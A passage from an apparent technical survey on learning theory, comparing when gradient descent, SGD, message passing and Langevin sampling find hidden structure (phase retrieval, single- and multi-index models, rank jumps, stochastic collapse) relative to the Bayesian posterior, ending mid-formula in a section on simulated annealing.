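Without label noise, however, Gaussian elimination solves the problem quickly. Each example is a linear equation in 100 unknowns, in arithmetic where 1 + 1 = 0. Slightly more than 100 examples determine the solution, and elimination finds it in about a million steps. It succeeds because it combines individual examples exactly, which a statistical-query algorithm cannot do. Random systems of such equations, known as XOR-SAT, are an exception to the overlap gap conjecture for the same reason. Elimination finds a solution even though the solutions can be far apart.

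The exception breaks down easily when labels are noisy. If 20% of the labels are wrong, the chance that 100 randomly chosen equations are all correct is about 2 in 10 billion, and a single wrong equation usually makes the answer wrong. Noise is therefore part of the reason to believe that a hard phase is real. The binary perceptron has noiseless labels, so its hard phase is credible only because no algebraic shortcut is known.

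Statistical-query bounds can also overestimate how many samples efficient methods need in noisy problems. Maleki and colleagues give the example of recovering a hidden pattern in a four-dimensional array with p entries along each side. Statistical-query algorithms need on the order of p³ noisy samples if the array is symmetric and p⁴ if it is not, while a method based on eigenvectors needs only about p².

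The most direct evidence of hardness is a reduction, a proof that a fast algorithm for one problem would also solve another that people have long failed to solve efficiently. Benedetti and colleagues cite such a result for a variant of the binary perceptron in which each weighted sum must lie within a narrow band around zero. A good enough fast algorithm for this variant would approximate the shortest vector in any lattice (a regular grid of points in many dimensions), which cryptographers believe is hard.

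## When does gradient descent fall short of other efficient methods?

In a hard phase, every efficient method tried so far fails. Gradient descent can also fail on data from which another efficient method finds the answer. For example, Gaussian elimination solves noiseless sparse parity problems on which gradient descent can fail. Researchers have measured this gap most precisely on targets that depend on the input through only a few hidden directions.

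### Targets with hidden directions

In a single-index model, the label depends on the input x only through one number, z = w*·x, where w* is a hidden direction of length 1, as in y = z². In a multi-index model, the label depends on several such numbers, as in y = ReLU(z₁) + ReLU(z₂), a teacher network with two hidden units. The input has d independent Gaussian entries, and the learner has to find the hidden directions.

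A method achieves weak recovery if the cosine of the angle between its estimate and w* (ignoring the sign) stays above a fixed positive number as d grows. For a random guess, the cosine is about 1/√d, or 0.03 in 1,000 dimensions.

Researchers call the case y = z² phase retrieval, after an imaging problem in which a detector records the intensity of light but loses its phase. Solving it is equivalent to training a one-layer network with a quadratic activation function (*Phase Retrieval*, 2022). *Complex Dynamics in Simple Neural Networks* (Sarao Mannelli, Biroli and colleagues, 2020) lists the known thresholds for noiseless labels. Below 0.5 examples per dimension, no method beats a random guess, and above 0.5 efficient methods achieve weak recovery. One example per dimension is enough to determine w* exactly, apart from its sign, but message passing needs 1.13 to recover it. The hard phase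 therefore covers only exact recovery between 1 and 1.13 examples per dimension.

### How many examples SGD needs

For many other targets, the number of examples SGD needs grows much faster than d. Two exponents describe this growth. Both are defined with the Hermite polynomials z, z² − 1, z³ − 3z, z⁴ − 6z² + 3 and so on, which are uncorrelated with one another when z is Gaussian.

The information exponent q is the degree of the lowest Hermite polynomial that correlates with the label. It is 2 for y = z² and 4 for y = z⁴ − 6z² + 3. Suppose one neuron learns from a stream of examples, using each once. If the neuron's weights have a small overlap m with w*, the part of the average gradient that points towards w* is proportional to m^(q−1). At a random start, m is about 1/√d, so this part has size about d^(−(q−1)/2). The noise in the average of n gradients has length about √(d/n). The averaged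 gradient therefore aligns with w* better than a random guess does only when n exceeds about d^(q−1). With q = 4 and d = 1,000, that is about a billion examples.

The generative exponent s is the lowest degree that correlates with some function of the label, not necessarily the label itself. For y = z⁴ − 6z² + 3, s is 2 because y² correlates with z² − 1. Statistical-query algorithms need about d^(s/2) examples, or d if d is larger. The table ignores constants and logarithms.

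| Label | Information exponent | Generative exponent | Examples for one-pass SGD | Statistical-query bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| z² | 2 | 2 | d | d |
| z³ − 3z | 3 | 1 | d² | d |
| z⁴ − 6z² + 3 | 4 | 2 | d³ | d |
| z²·e^(−z²) | 4 | 4 | d³ | d² |

Using each batch more than once closes the gap for polynomials. One step on an example (x, y) moves a neuron's weights by η·y·σ′(w·x)·x, where η is the learning rate and σ′ the slope of the activation function. This changes the neuron's input on that example by η·y·σ′(w·x)·|x|². The next gradient on the example depends on this new input, so it contains higher powers of y. The first step has in effect transformed the label, which makes the generative exponent the relevant one. Chen, Wu and colleagues credit two 2024 studies with showing that SGD with reused batches learns polynomial targets from about d examples, up to logarithmic factors.

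Smoothing the loss, by averaging it over a neighbourhood of the current weights, also reduces the number of examples required from d^(q−1) to d^(q/2), or from a billion to a million in the case above. Neither smoothing nor reuse was known to reach the bound when the generative exponent is 3 or more. Chen, Wu and colleagues proved that a gradient-based algorithm for two-layer networks, which also perturbs the weights in a particular way, reaches it for every generative exponent. In their test on y = z²·e^(−z²), the number of examples needed grew roughly as d², as the bound allows. The algorithm was designed for single-index targets, so the result doesn't establish that ordinary training is this efficient.

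For multi-index targets, a network can find some directions first and use them to find others. Emmanuel Abbe, Enric Boix-Adserà and Theodor Misiakiewicz measured the difficulty by a leap exponent, the largest degree in new directions that the network must learn at once when it learns the target in the easiest order. For y = z₁ + z₁z₂z₃, the network first finds z₁ from the linear term. The product then has degree 2 in the remaining directions, so the leap is 2. The target y = z₁z₂z₃ has a leap of 3 because it has no lower-degree term from which the network can first find z₁. When the leap is at least 2, one-pass SGD should need about d^(leap−1) examples, by the counting argument above.

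### One neuron on phase retrieval

Full-batch gradient descent reuses all its data at every step, so on phase retrieval it can learn from a fixed number of examples per dimension, though that number can be far above the best possible. In *Phase Transitions for Feature Learning in Neural Networks*, Montanari and Wang (2026) trained a single neuron on noiseless labels y = z². They used the GeLU activation, a smooth relative of ReLU, and the Huber loss, which is quadratic for small errors and linear for large ones. They ran 60 trials for each setting, in 1,000 to 4,000 dimensions, and counted a trial as a success if the cosine with w* reached 0.5.

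The neuron's success rate rose from near zero to near one at about 6 examples per dimension. In 1,000 dimensions, it needs about 6,000 examples, while a good method needs little more than 500. The best efficient method for weak recovery in this problem matches the information-theoretic limit, so none of this 12-fold gap comes from a hard phase.

The best efficient method is a spectral one. It builds the matrix

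M = (1/n)·Σ T(y_i)·x_i x_iᵀ

where T is a function of the label, and uses one of its extreme eigenvectors as the estimate. With T(y) = y, the average of M is I + 2w*w*ᵀ, so its top eigenvector is w*. In a finite sample, noise spreads the other eigenvalues over a band, and the eigenvector reveals w* only if its eigenvalue lies outside the band. T(y) = y works badly because a few examples with very large labels dominate the sum. The best T needs only 0.5 examples per dimension.

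Gradient descent turns out to do something similar. Montanari and Wang divide its training into two stages. In the first few steps the neuron fits the training data somewhat better, but its overlap with w* stays near zero. The gradient then becomes small, and the curvature of the loss determines what happens next. For one neuron, the Hessian (the matrix of curvatures) is

H = (1/n)·Σ g_i·x_i x_iᵀ, with g = ℓ″·σ′² + ℓ′·σ″

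where ℓ′ and ℓ″ are the first and second derivatives of the loss with respect to the prediction. This is the same kind of matrix as M, with g in place of T. Above 6 examples per dimension, H has an isolated negative eigenvalue whose eigenvector is correlated with w*. The loss falls in that direction, so the neuron moves along it. Below the threshold, no such eigenvector exists. The threshold is higher than 0.5 because the loss, the activation function and the early steps determine g, and nothing makes it the best choice for revealing w*.

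If the negative eigenvalue is −κ, the overlap grows roughly as e^(κt)/√d, where t is the number of steps times the learning rate. Escape therefore takes a time of about log(d)/(2κ). This slow departure from a saddle, also seen in earlier sections, requires no noise.

The early steps also make the escape harder. At the random starting weights, the Hessian has a direction towards w* when there are more than about 4.35 examples per dimension. After ten steps the requirement rises to 5.85, and extrapolating to long times gives about 6.05. With 5 examples per dimension, the Hessian therefore has such a direction at the start but loses it after a few steps of fitting the data. In moderate dimensions the two stages overlap, and Montanari and Wang note that a network may then learn the direction somewhat below the limiting threshold.

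The same applies to multi-index targets. For y = ReLU(z₁) + ReLU(z₂), swapping the two hidden units leaves the label unchanged. A network can learn the sum of their directions in a few steps. The difference is hard to learn because the average of z₁ − z₂ does not depend on the label, even once z₁ + z₂ is known. A network has to find this difference through the Hessian before its units can specialise.

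### The grokking curve

In one run with 5,000 dimensions and 17.5 examples per dimension, the training loss fell while the test loss stayed near its initial value. At about step 80 the neuron aligned with w*, and the gap between the two losses closed. Both losses levelled off near 0.6 because a GeLU neuron outputs almost zero for very negative inputs and cannot represent z² on both sides of zero.

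The delay shrinks with more data. Alignment took about 300 steps at 10 examples per dimension and about 100 at 15. At 50 the neuron learned quickly with almost no gap, and at 5 it never learned. This pattern is expected if the negative eigenvalue shrinks to zero at the threshold.

The early stage is less extreme than the memorisation seen in modular addition, because one neuron with 5,000 weights cannot fit 87,500 unrelated labels. The example shows that a saddle can delay the drop in test loss, but not that a saddle causes the much longer delays in transformers.

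### What has a proof

Montanari and Wang prove that gradient descent learns nothing about the hard directions in any fixed number of steps as the dimension grows. They also prove where the Hessian along the training path acquires its negative eigenvalue, both for one neuron and for very wide networks. This is hard because the weights depend on the same data as the Hessian. Earlier analyses avoided that dependence by computing the Hessian on fresh examples. In the long-time limit, they assume that the path settles down.

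The claim that gradient descent then follows the negative direction to w* is a heuristic, because it concerns a number of steps that grows with log d, and the proofs don't cover that many. The simulations support it, since the predicted thresholds match the observed ones for both activation functions tested. The theorems also assume Gaussian inputs and a loss with a continuous second derivative, which the Huber loss lacks.

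### Starting point, loss and width

Several changes to the training setup move the threshold for gradient descent. Starting from the best spectral estimate instead of random weights lowered it by a factor of about 5, to around 1.2. The remaining gap between 1.2 and 0.5 may be partly due to the success criterion, since reaching a cosine of 0.5 is harder than weak recovery.

Replacing GeLU with an activation function that is quadratic near zero lowered the threshold to about 3.6. When such a neuron starts from tiny weights, the gradient is negligible and the Hessian is proportional to (1/n)·Σ ℓ′(y_i, 0)·x_i x_iᵀ, so the loss determines how much weight each example gets. Squared error weights each example by its label y, and the Huber loss caps that weight, which limits the influence of extreme labels. In principle the loss can be chosen to produce the best possible weighting, and Montanari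 and Wang note that for single-index targets a gradient-based method of this kind succeeds down to the best efficient threshold.

Greater width also helped, and with five GeLU neurons the transition was at about 3.5 examples per dimension. But the threshold rose slightly in simulations where the width grew in proportion to the dimension, and it is unknown whether it keeps falling as networks get wider at a fixed dimension. The theory covers networks with one neuron or very many, but not five. For more general targets, Montanari and Wang report a 2025 proof that two-layer networks trained one layer at a time learn a broad class of multi-index models from about d examples, up to logarithmic factors, though the proof does not determine the constant.

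### Gradient flow among bad minima

The idea that the Hessian provides a way out is older. Sarao Mannelli and colleagues studied phase retrieval with a quadratic neuron, which can represent the target exactly. They kept the length of the weight vector fixed and minimised Σ((w·x_i)² − y_i)² by gradient flow (gradient descent with tiny steps).

When trained on random labels, where there is no direction w* to find, gradient descent settled at a plateau in the loss. Physicists call the configurations at this level threshold states. They are the most numerous minima, and the smallest eigenvalue of their Hessian is zero, so they are barely stable. With real labels in 16,384 dimensions, runs with 6 examples per dimension stayed on the plateau, while runs with 18 or 24 left it quickly and found w*. With 12, some runs escaped after a long wait and others did not. When a run escaped, one negative eigenvalue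 of the Hessian separated from the rest, and its eigenvector pointed towards w*.

Their formula put the threshold at about 13.8 examples per dimension. However, many runs in up to 8,192 dimensions succeeded with fewer than 7, and they could not explain the difference. The threshold may rise with the dimension, which would fit the failures at 12 in the larger runs. The calculation also relies on an approximate, non-rigorous description of the threshold states, and Montanari and Wang say that such analyses give the right picture but are not exact in general. The 13.8 and 6.0 thresholds aren't directly comparable because the losses and activation functions differ.

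Bad minima don't always stop descent. For another model, combining a noisy matrix and a noisy tensor, Sarao Mannelli and colleagues cite an earlier proof that good minima can be found with high probability even when exponentially many bad ones exist. Gradient flow reaches the threshold states first, and if these have a downhill direction towards the answer, it follows that direction before reaching the bad minima, which lie at lower loss. The number of minima in a loss therefore doesn't predict whether training gets trapped.

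### A posterior sampler that is slower than message passing

The thresholds so far are for methods that minimise a loss rather than sample from the posterior. *Marvels and pitfalls of the Langevin algorithm in noisy high-dimensional inference* (Sarao Mannelli, Biroli and colleagues, 2018) studies Langevin dynamics, whose long-run distribution is exactly the posterior. The task is to recover a hidden vector x* from a matrix with entries x*_i x*_j plus noise of variance Δ₂ and a three-way array with entries x*_i x*_j x*_k plus noise of variance Δ₃, with suitable scaling.

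Message passing finds x* whenever Δ₂ is below 1, whatever the value of Δ₃, but Langevin dynamics sometimes fails there. At Δ₃ = 1, the time Langevin dynamics needs appears to become infinite as Δ₂ rises to about 0.72. The posterior at this Δ₃ contains information about x* only when Δ₂ is below 1, so there is no hard phase. When Δ₂ is between about 0.72 and 1, message passing quickly reaches the informative posterior, but Langevin dynamics stays uncorrelated with x*, even though the posterior is its equilibrium distribution.

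Making the array less noisy makes this worse, although it adds information. Near zero overlap the array exerts almost no pull towards x*, because its pull is proportional to the square of the overlap while that of the matrix is proportional to the overlap itself. The array does make the landscape rougher, however. In the approximate argument, Langevin dynamics first settles into a threshold state. If q is the typical overlap between two configurations in the same state, a small overlap with x* is multiplied at each step by

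(1 − q)/Δ₂

At Δ₂ = 0.7 and Δ₃ = 2, the factor is about 1.11 and the overlap grows. Lowering Δ₃ to 0.5 leaves the configurations less room to move, so the factor falls to about 0.80 and the overlap decays. The factor equals 1 when Δ₃ = 2Δ₂², which gives Δ₂ ≈ 0.71 at Δ₃ = 1, close to the 0.72 from the numerical solution. Sarao Mannelli and colleagues did not prove that the time becomes infinite. Their equations are exact for large systems over times that don't grow with system size, but they estimated the threshold by extrapolating the numerical solutions.

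They also found that the sampler avoids the trap if it starts with only the matrix and introduces the array gradually. This is odd from a Bayesian viewpoint, because the sampler does better with a deliberately wrong model than with the true one. For message passing, by contrast, using the wrong parameters provably never helps. The remedy requires knowing which part of the loss is easy to optimise, which is rarely clear in other problems.

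### Three different outcomes from the same data

The posterior, the best known efficient method and gradient descent can therefore give three different results on the same data. Phase retrieval with a quadratic neuron is the clearest example.

| Examples per dimension | Posterior | Best known efficient method | Gradient flow from random weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | No better than a guess | No better than a guess | No better than a guess |
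| 1.05 | Exact recovery | Partial alignment | No better than a guess |
| 3 | Exact recovery | Exact recovery | No better than a guess |
| 24 | Exact recovery | Exact recovery | Exact recovery |

The entries for gradient flow at 1.05 and 3 examples per dimension are predictions for large dimensions. At 3 examples per dimension, the failure is a clear case of kinetic control. A solution with zero loss exists, it has the higher posterior probability, and a fast algorithm finds it, but gradient flow remains at a higher loss. Adding data eventually frees the run by making the trap unstable, without lowering the temperature or raising the noise. The threshold for gradient flow therefore acts as a spinodal, with the number of examples per dimension as the control parameter.

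The GeLU experiment is harder to interpret because the figure of 0.5 refers to a learner that knows the true rule, y = z². A GeLU neuron cannot represent this rule, and its own posterior might start to favour w* only with more examples. The effect of the starting point is better evidence of trapping. Between about 1.2 and 6 examples per dimension, a neuron that starts from the spectral estimate ends up aligned with w*, while one that starts from random weights does not. If the neuron's posterior has a single dominant phase in this range, at least one of the two must have ended outside it, but the comparison alone doesn't show which.

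These thresholds also come from full-batch gradient descent, gradient flow and Langevin dynamics. SGD adds batch noise, so its threshold could differ from theirs. Measuring it would require varying the batch size on the same phase-retrieval data while keeping the loss, activation function and starting weights fixed.

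## Can training settle where the posterior never would?

Batch noise can shift the threshold at which training finds a hidden direction. In some models it also drives the weights into a region of higher loss and keeps them there, although the posterior has almost no mass in that region. This is possible because batch noise, unlike the noise in Langevin dynamics, can vanish at some settings of the weights.

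### Regions that training cannot leave

Suppose a hidden neuron's incoming weights, bias and outgoing weights are all zero, and its activation function maps 0 to 0. The neuron outputs 0, so its outgoing weights have zero gradient. Its output doesn't affect the rest of the network, so its incoming weights and bias have zero gradient too. Similarly, two neurons with the same incoming weights, bias and outgoing weights always have the same gradient, so they stay identical. *Stochastic Collapse* (Chen, Kunin and colleagues, 2023) calls each of these sets of weight settings invariant, because a run that starts inside one never leaves it, whatever the batch size or learning rate.

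Noise can draw runs into an invariant set, though they don't normally start inside one. Suppose a weight grows by 60% or halves at each step, with equal probability. It grows by 5% per step on average, but one step of each kind multiplies it by 1.6 × 0.5 = 0.8. After 100 steps its typical size is about 0.00001 of its starting size, and the average is high only because of a few runs in which it grew unusually often.

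In continuous time, the same competition is

dθ = μθ dt + ζθ dB

where θ is the distance from the invariant set, μ the growth rate, ζ the strength of the noise and dB a random kick with variance dt. The logarithm of θ drifts at the rate μ − ζ²/2, so θ collapses to zero if

μ < ζ²/2

Near an invariant set, μ is minus the curvature of the loss, and ζ² is proportional to the learning rate divided by the batch size. With enough noise, a run can therefore settle at a saddle or even a local maximum of the loss.

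Chen, Kunin and colleagues illustrate this with the loss ¼(θ² − μ)² and noise of strength ζθ. With μ = 1, the minima are at ±1, zero is a local maximum, and collapse to zero should begin at ζ = √2 ≈ 1.41. Their simulations show a sudden change there. The values in this table come from the exact formula for the long-run distribution.

| Noise strength ζ | Long-run chance of being within 0.01 of zero |
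|---|---|
| 0.5 | about 1 in 10 trillion |
| 1.0 | 1% |
| 1.2 | 17% |
| 1.3 | 43% |
| 1.4 | 91% |
| 1.5 | 100% |

The loss is 0.25 higher at zero than at the minima. With 100 examples and a flat prior, the posterior density at zero is therefore about 70 billion times lower than at either minimum, yet a training run with enough noise is certain to end at zero.

### Patterns that SGD never learns

Chen, Kunin and colleagues also analysed a two-layer linear student that learns from a noisy teacher. As in the linear networks discussed earlier, the data contain several modes of different strengths, and each mode evolves separately. Under their assumptions about the noise and the starting weights, the student never learns a mode of strength s if

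s < ηζ²/2

where η is the learning rate and ζ now stands for the amplitude of the gradient noise. With η = 0.1 and ζ = 1, it ignores every mode weaker than 0.05.

The posterior has a different threshold. Learning a mode lowers the loss by s²/2. If it also raises the LLC by 1, the posterior favours learning the mode once n·s²/2 exceeds log n, ignoring constants. This puts the threshold at about 0.043 for 10,000 examples, close to SGD's, but at about 0.005 for a million. SGD's threshold does not fall with n if the gradient noise stays the same. At a million examples, this student would therefore fail to learn modes with s between 0.005 and 0.05, even though the posterior favours learning them.

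Lowering the learning rate lets some of these modes grow again, but the delay depends on how long the student trained at the higher rate. A mode of strength 0.03 typically shrinks at a rate of 0.04 per unit of time at η = 0.1 and grows at a rate of 0.05 at η = 0.01. After 500 time units at the higher learning rate, the mode needs about 400 at the lower one to recover. This delay can help when data are scarce, because the weakest modes are then mostly noise.

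Chen, Kunin and colleagues looked for collapse in two image-recognition networks, training VGG-16 on CIFAR-10 and ResNet-18 on CIFAR-100. They found large groups of neurons in the same layer with nearly identical incoming and outgoing weights. Higher learning rates left fewer independent neurons, as the theory predicts. The theory predicts the same for smaller batches, but changing the batch size had complex effects.

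They also trained the networks at a learning rate of 0.1 for different lengths of time before lowering it to 0.01. The training loss and test accuracy had levelled off by 10,000 steps, but training longer at the high rate still gave fewer independent neurons and a higher final test accuracy.

These experiments show that SGD simplifies networks, but not that it simplifies them more than the posterior would. A network with many duplicate neurons usually has a lower LLC, so the posterior also puts more mass near it if it fits the data equally well. Only a collapse that raises the loss can take training to a region with little posterior mass.

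### One-way jumps between ranks

A penalty on the weights can also make a region impossible to leave. *Implicit bias of SGD in $L_2$-regularized linear DNNs* (Wang and Jacot, 2023) studies linear networks trained to fill in the missing entries of a matrix. The networks have at least three layers of weights and an L2 penalty, which is the same as weight decay for plain SGD. Different local minima correspond to matrices of different rank, and gradient descent can get stuck at one whose rank is too high.

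They prove that SGD can jump from a higher rank to a lower one but not back. For each rank r, there is a region that contains all the minima of rank r or less. If the penalty is small enough, and the learning rate is small enough for that penalty, a run inside this region has zero probability of leaving it. From any starting point, SGD eventually enters the region for every r ≥ 1.

The penalty outweighs the data's pull on a very weak mode, as in the three-layer network calculated earlier. This holds whichever example SGD draws, so a run can't leave. Gaussian noise could always push the mode back over the barrier because it has no maximum size, but the gradient from a single matrix entry is bounded.

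A run enters the region through an unlikely sequence of draws. If SGD happens to sample only entries from the same r columns for long enough, the penalty shrinks the other columns almost to zero. This takes about 1/(λη) steps, ignoring constants and logarithms, where λ is the strength of the penalty. For a matrix with two columns, λ = 0.1 and η = 0.2, SGD would have to sample the same column for 50 consecutive steps, which has a probability of about 10⁻¹⁵.

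Jumps can happen much sooner than this argument guarantees. Wang and Jacot trained a three-layer network with these values on a 2 × 2 matrix with one missing entry, and it jumped to rank 1 at about step 2,000. Copies that branched off before the jump, with a smaller penalty and learning rate, got the missing entry wrong, while copies that branched off afterwards got it right. On a harder version of the matrix, none of five three-layer networks jumped within 5,000 steps, but all five four-layer networks did.

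If the true matrix has rank 3 and the network sees enough of its entries, the posterior favours rank 3. SGD stays at rank 3 only temporarily, if it gets there at all, because every long-run distribution lies in the region for rank 1 or less. Training for longer therefore takes the network further from the Bayes-favoured phase. Wang and Jacot warn that the wait for a jump to a lower rank can be "absurdly large" in practice. Their proof that jumps occur also relies on sampling with replacement, whereas most training goes through a shuffled data set.

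Ersoy and Wiesner's networks did move to a higher rank after thousands of epochs, but this doesn't contradict the theorem, which applies only to runs that start inside the region and use a learning rate below some unspecified limit. They saw escapes at learning rates as low as 0.0005, so either the limit is lower still or the weights of the missing mode were not small enough at the start. The theorem does conflict with their explanation, an Arrhenius law, under which the wait before an escape grows as the learning rate falls but stays finite. The theorem implies that the wait is infinite below the limit. Restarting the same runs with the missing mode's weights ten or a hundred times smaller would help settle this.

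### Slow movement near degenerate points

Degenerate points can also hold a run when their loss is no higher than that of their surroundings. For the loss x²y², one of the earlier examples of the LLC, the near-optimal region around each axis is widest where the axes cross. A Langevin run at temperature T that moves along the x-axis also fluctuates in y. Averaged over these fluctuations, the slope of the loss pulls the run towards the crossing with a force of T/x. The posterior is also denser near the crossing, with as much mass between x = 0.01 and x = 0.1 as between 0.1 and 1, provided that n is large enough for the loss to confine y over this range.

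SGD doesn't have this pull if its noise disappears at zero loss. *Langevin dynamics along the zero set of real-analytic potentials* (2026) similarly contrasts the posterior, which concentrates at the most singular points, with the local search practitioners use. It studies how such points affect SGD at small learning rates, but its theory doesn't cover non-analytic activation functions such as ReLU.

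From the porous-space model of late training in *Almost Bayesian*, Max Hennick and Stijn De Baerdemacker derive how long a run takes to pass through a region. Under simplifying assumptions, the time at loss tolerance ε is proportional to

ε^λ / (D·C)

where λ is the LLC, D the speed of diffusion and C a measure of how large and accessible the exits are. At ε = 0.01, lowering the LLC by 1 makes the passage 100 times slower if D and C stay the same. A region with a low LLC is therefore hard to leave because it is large, and small exits make it harder still.

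Hennick and De Baerdemacker measured how far the weights moved over time. In ordinary diffusion, distance grows as time to the power 0.5. The power was between 0.32 and 0.49 in three small language models and below 0.01 in fine-tuned image networks, where the weights had almost stopped moving. Training therefore slows down as the model predicts, but these fits don't test whether the LLC causes the slowing. The theory sets the power to d/(2λ), where λ is the LLC and d, the spectral dimension, measures how fast the run reaches new weights. Hennick and De Baerdemacker calculated d from the observed power and the LLC, so any value of the LLC would have fitted equally well. Their check that d is at most λ doesn't test the LLC either, because it is equivalent to checking that the power is at most 0.5.

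### A posterior corrected for accessibility

If the LLC is roughly constant over a region and SGD settles into a steady state there, the model predicts that its distribution is proportional to

e^(−γL_n(w)/D)

where γ is a friction constant. Apart from the prior, this is the posterior for a data set of γ/D examples instead of n. Raising SGD's distribution to the power nD/γ and multiplying by the prior should therefore give the ordinary posterior. Hennick and De Baerdemacker describe this as a correction for how accessible different weights are to SGD.

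The correction can't recover a phase that SGD never enters. Suppose 90% of runs end in phase A, 10% in phase B and none in phase C. If the power is 0.5, the corrected shares are 75%, 25% and zero. If it is 2, they are about 99%, 1% and zero. Phase C stays at zero even if it holds nearly all of the posterior. If a few runs do reach C, the correction changes its share based on how often SGD entered it, not on the height of the barrier around it. The formula also describes a steady state within one region, so it doesn't determine the shares of regions that SGD can't move between.

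The experiment that supports the correction probably could not have revealed such a phase either. Hennick and De Baerdemacker trained 500 small networks from different random weights to separate two interlocking crescents of points, and grouped the solutions into clusters. They then sampled the posterior with short Langevin chains that started from the SGD solutions with the lowest loss and the lowest LLC. After the correction, the two distributions over clusters almost matched. But because the chains started from SGD solutions, a phase that SGD had missed would probably have been missing from both distributions.

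### Outcomes that depend on the path

The posterior does not depend on the order in which the data arrive, because updating on one half of the data and then on the other multiplies the same factors as updating on everything at once. *On Warm-Starting Neural Network Training* (2019) tests whether the same is true of training by comparing networks trained on a random half of the data and then on all of it with networks trained on all of it from fresh random weights. The warm-started networks generalised worse, and the gap was larger on CIFAR-10 than on SVHN, an easier set of images. Warm-starting did not significantly harm logistic regression, whose loss has no separate valleys.

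At least some of these networks must have ended up away from where the posterior would put them, because the same data and model led to different typical results. The comparison doesn't show that the networks with fresh weights reached the Bayes-favoured phase. It also doesn't show that a barrier was responsible, since a warm-started network might still be moving slowly towards the better solution. Dong's language models, which failed to form induction heads after too much plain text, are a more extreme case of the same dependence on order.

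A run may commit to a solution well before training ends. In *Noise-Driven Exploration and Transient Freezing Select Flat Minima in Stochastic Gradient Descent*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a network on MNIST with SGD and copied it at different times. They then trained each copy with noiseless full-batch gradient descent, which takes it to the bottom of the valley it is already in. Copies made early reached different solutions, judged by which test images they got wrong, but copies made after a certain time all reached similar ones. In most settings, this freezing happened by the time the network first classified every training image correctly.

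Stronger noise delayed freezing and led to flatter solutions, though test accuracy changed little. In their explanation, SGD moves between valleys early in training, but the barriers rise and the noise weakens as the loss landscape flattens, until the run can't leave its valley. The posterior also favours flatter valleys when the loss is equal, so here the noise pushes training toward the valleys the posterior favours. But the final valley depends on when the run froze, which has no counterpart in the posterior.

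*Linear Mode Connectivity and the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis* (2019) describes another test of commitment, in which two copies of a network are trained on differently ordered data and the error is measured along the straight line between their final weights. If the error doesn't rise, the network had already committed to one region by the time it was copied. As explained earlier, a rise would not show that a barrier separates the two solutions.

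### How close is SGD to Bayesian sampling?

The best evidence that SGD behaves like a Bayesian sampler comes from counting the functions it finds. In *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?* (2020), Mingard, Valle-Pérez and colleagues trained a network with two hidden layers of 1,024 units to distinguish even from odd handwritten digits. They trained it a million times on the same 10,000 images and recorded how each trained network labelled 100 test images. They treated each pattern of labels as a different function, which gives 2¹⁰⁰ (about 10³⁰) possible functions. For comparison, they drew a million samples from the posterior, approximated by the Gaussian process for infinitely wide networks.

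The same few tens of functions accounted for 90% of the probability in both cases. The probabilities of most of the common functions agreed to within a factor of ten. Similar experiments with other optimisers, architectures and data sets also gave strong correlations. Mingard and colleagues concluded that most of the preference for functions that generalise well is already in the prior, not added by SGD.

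This rules out a large effect of SGD on the predictions of these networks, since the experiment would have shown it if training had usually ended in functions with negligible posterior probability. Still, functions that never appeared in a million posterior samples accounted for 2.3% of the SGD runs, or about 23,000 of them, while functions that SGD never found accounted for only 0.04% of the posterior samples. SGD's mean test error was also slightly higher, at 1.88% against 1.61%. These differences could mean that some runs ended in functions with negligible posterior probability, but they could also come from the infinite-width approximation.

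The experiment was not designed to detect trapping, and several of its choices would hide it:

- The Gaussian process learns no features, so it has no feature-learning phase for SGD to miss. A network that wide, with standard scaling, may itself be close to lazy training.
- Networks with different internal solutions count as the same function if they agree on the 100 test images, even if they would behave differently on unusual inputs.
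- Training stopped as soon as the network fitted every training image, which leaves little time for collapse, rank jumps or slow drift. Some runs with the Adagrad optimiser continued for 64 more epochs, with similar results.
- Mingard and colleagues discarded runs that failed to fit the training data, which would include any that got stuck at a high loss.

Transformers can learn a task from examples in their input (in-context learning), and the strategy they use depends on how they were trained. *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally* (2025) explains these differences as a Bayesian trade-off between a strategy's loss and its complexity. Early in training, models use simpler strategies that generalise, and later they switch to more complex ones that fit the training data better.

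Kinetic control would produce the same order of events if simple strategies are quicker to learn, as the strong mode was in the two-layer network described earlier. Fitting a model to this order therefore can't distinguish preference from speed. If two networks get the same amount of training on the same data but in different orders, a trade-off that depends only on loss, complexity and the amount of data gives the same strategy in both, while kinetic control allows the strategies to differ.

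## Which methods free a trapped network, and at what cost?

Methods for freeing a trapped network fall into three groups. Some speed up the crossing between phases without changing which solution training favors. Others make training favor large regions of good solutions. The rest change the loss landscape to remove the trap. Several of these methods also improve test accuracy through unrelated effects such as averaging, so higher accuracy alone doesn't show that a network has left a metastable phase.

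### Simulated annealing

Simulated annealing is a random search that always accepts moves that lower the loss. It accepts a move that raises the loss by ΔE with probability e^(−ΔE/T). The search crosses barriers easily at first, when the temperature T is high, and less easily as T falls.

Bruce Hajek proved in *Cooling Schedules for Optimal Annealing* how slowly the temperature T has to fall. With T = c/log(1 + t) at step t, the search converges to the lowest loss only if c is at least d*, the depth of the deepest local minimum that isn't global. *Simulated annealing from continuum to discretization* (2021) describes d* as roughly the largest hill between a local minimum and the global one.

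Bertsimas and Tsitsiklis (1992), in *Simulated Annealing*, explain the logarithmic schedule T = c/log t by summing the chances of escape over all steps. The chance of climbing out of a valley of depth d* at step t is about e^(−d*/T), which equals t^(−d*/c) under this schedule. The sum is infinite if c ≥ d*. Otherwise it is finite, so the search eventually stops escaping and may remain in the wrong valley permanently. Journel and Monmarché (2021), in *Convergence of the kinetic annealing for general potentials*, proved that cooling too fast also fails when the search has momentum.

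With d* = c = 1, reaching T = 0.05 takes about 500 million steps, and reaching T = 0.02 takes about 5 × 10²¹. Bertsimas and Tsitsiklis note that the known bounds are too weak to prove that annealing beats checking every possible solution. In practice, people multiply the temperature by a fixed factor at each step, which is much faster but has no guarantee. In the comparisons they review, this kind of annealing was at best about 5% better than a traditional method at dividing networks into two parts, given the same computing time, and it consistently lost to a specialised method on the travelling salesman problem.

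Cooling to zero also steers the search toward the lowest loss, which may not be in the Bayes-favoured phase. To sample from the posterior, cooling has to stop at T = 1/n, where n is the number of training examples and T is measured in units of the average loss.

Kontoyiannis and Meyn (2026), in *Fast PAC Global Optimization via Restarted Langevin*, propose a cheaper way to find the lowest loss. They run N noisy searches at a fixed temperature, keep the best point that any of them visited, and follow the gradient downhill from there. Let ε be the required accuracy and δ the allowed probability of failure. To leading order at low temperature, the two costs are

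annealing: (1/δ)^(E/ε)

noisy searches, then descent: N·(1/δ)^(E/(ηN)) + a multiple of log(1/ε)

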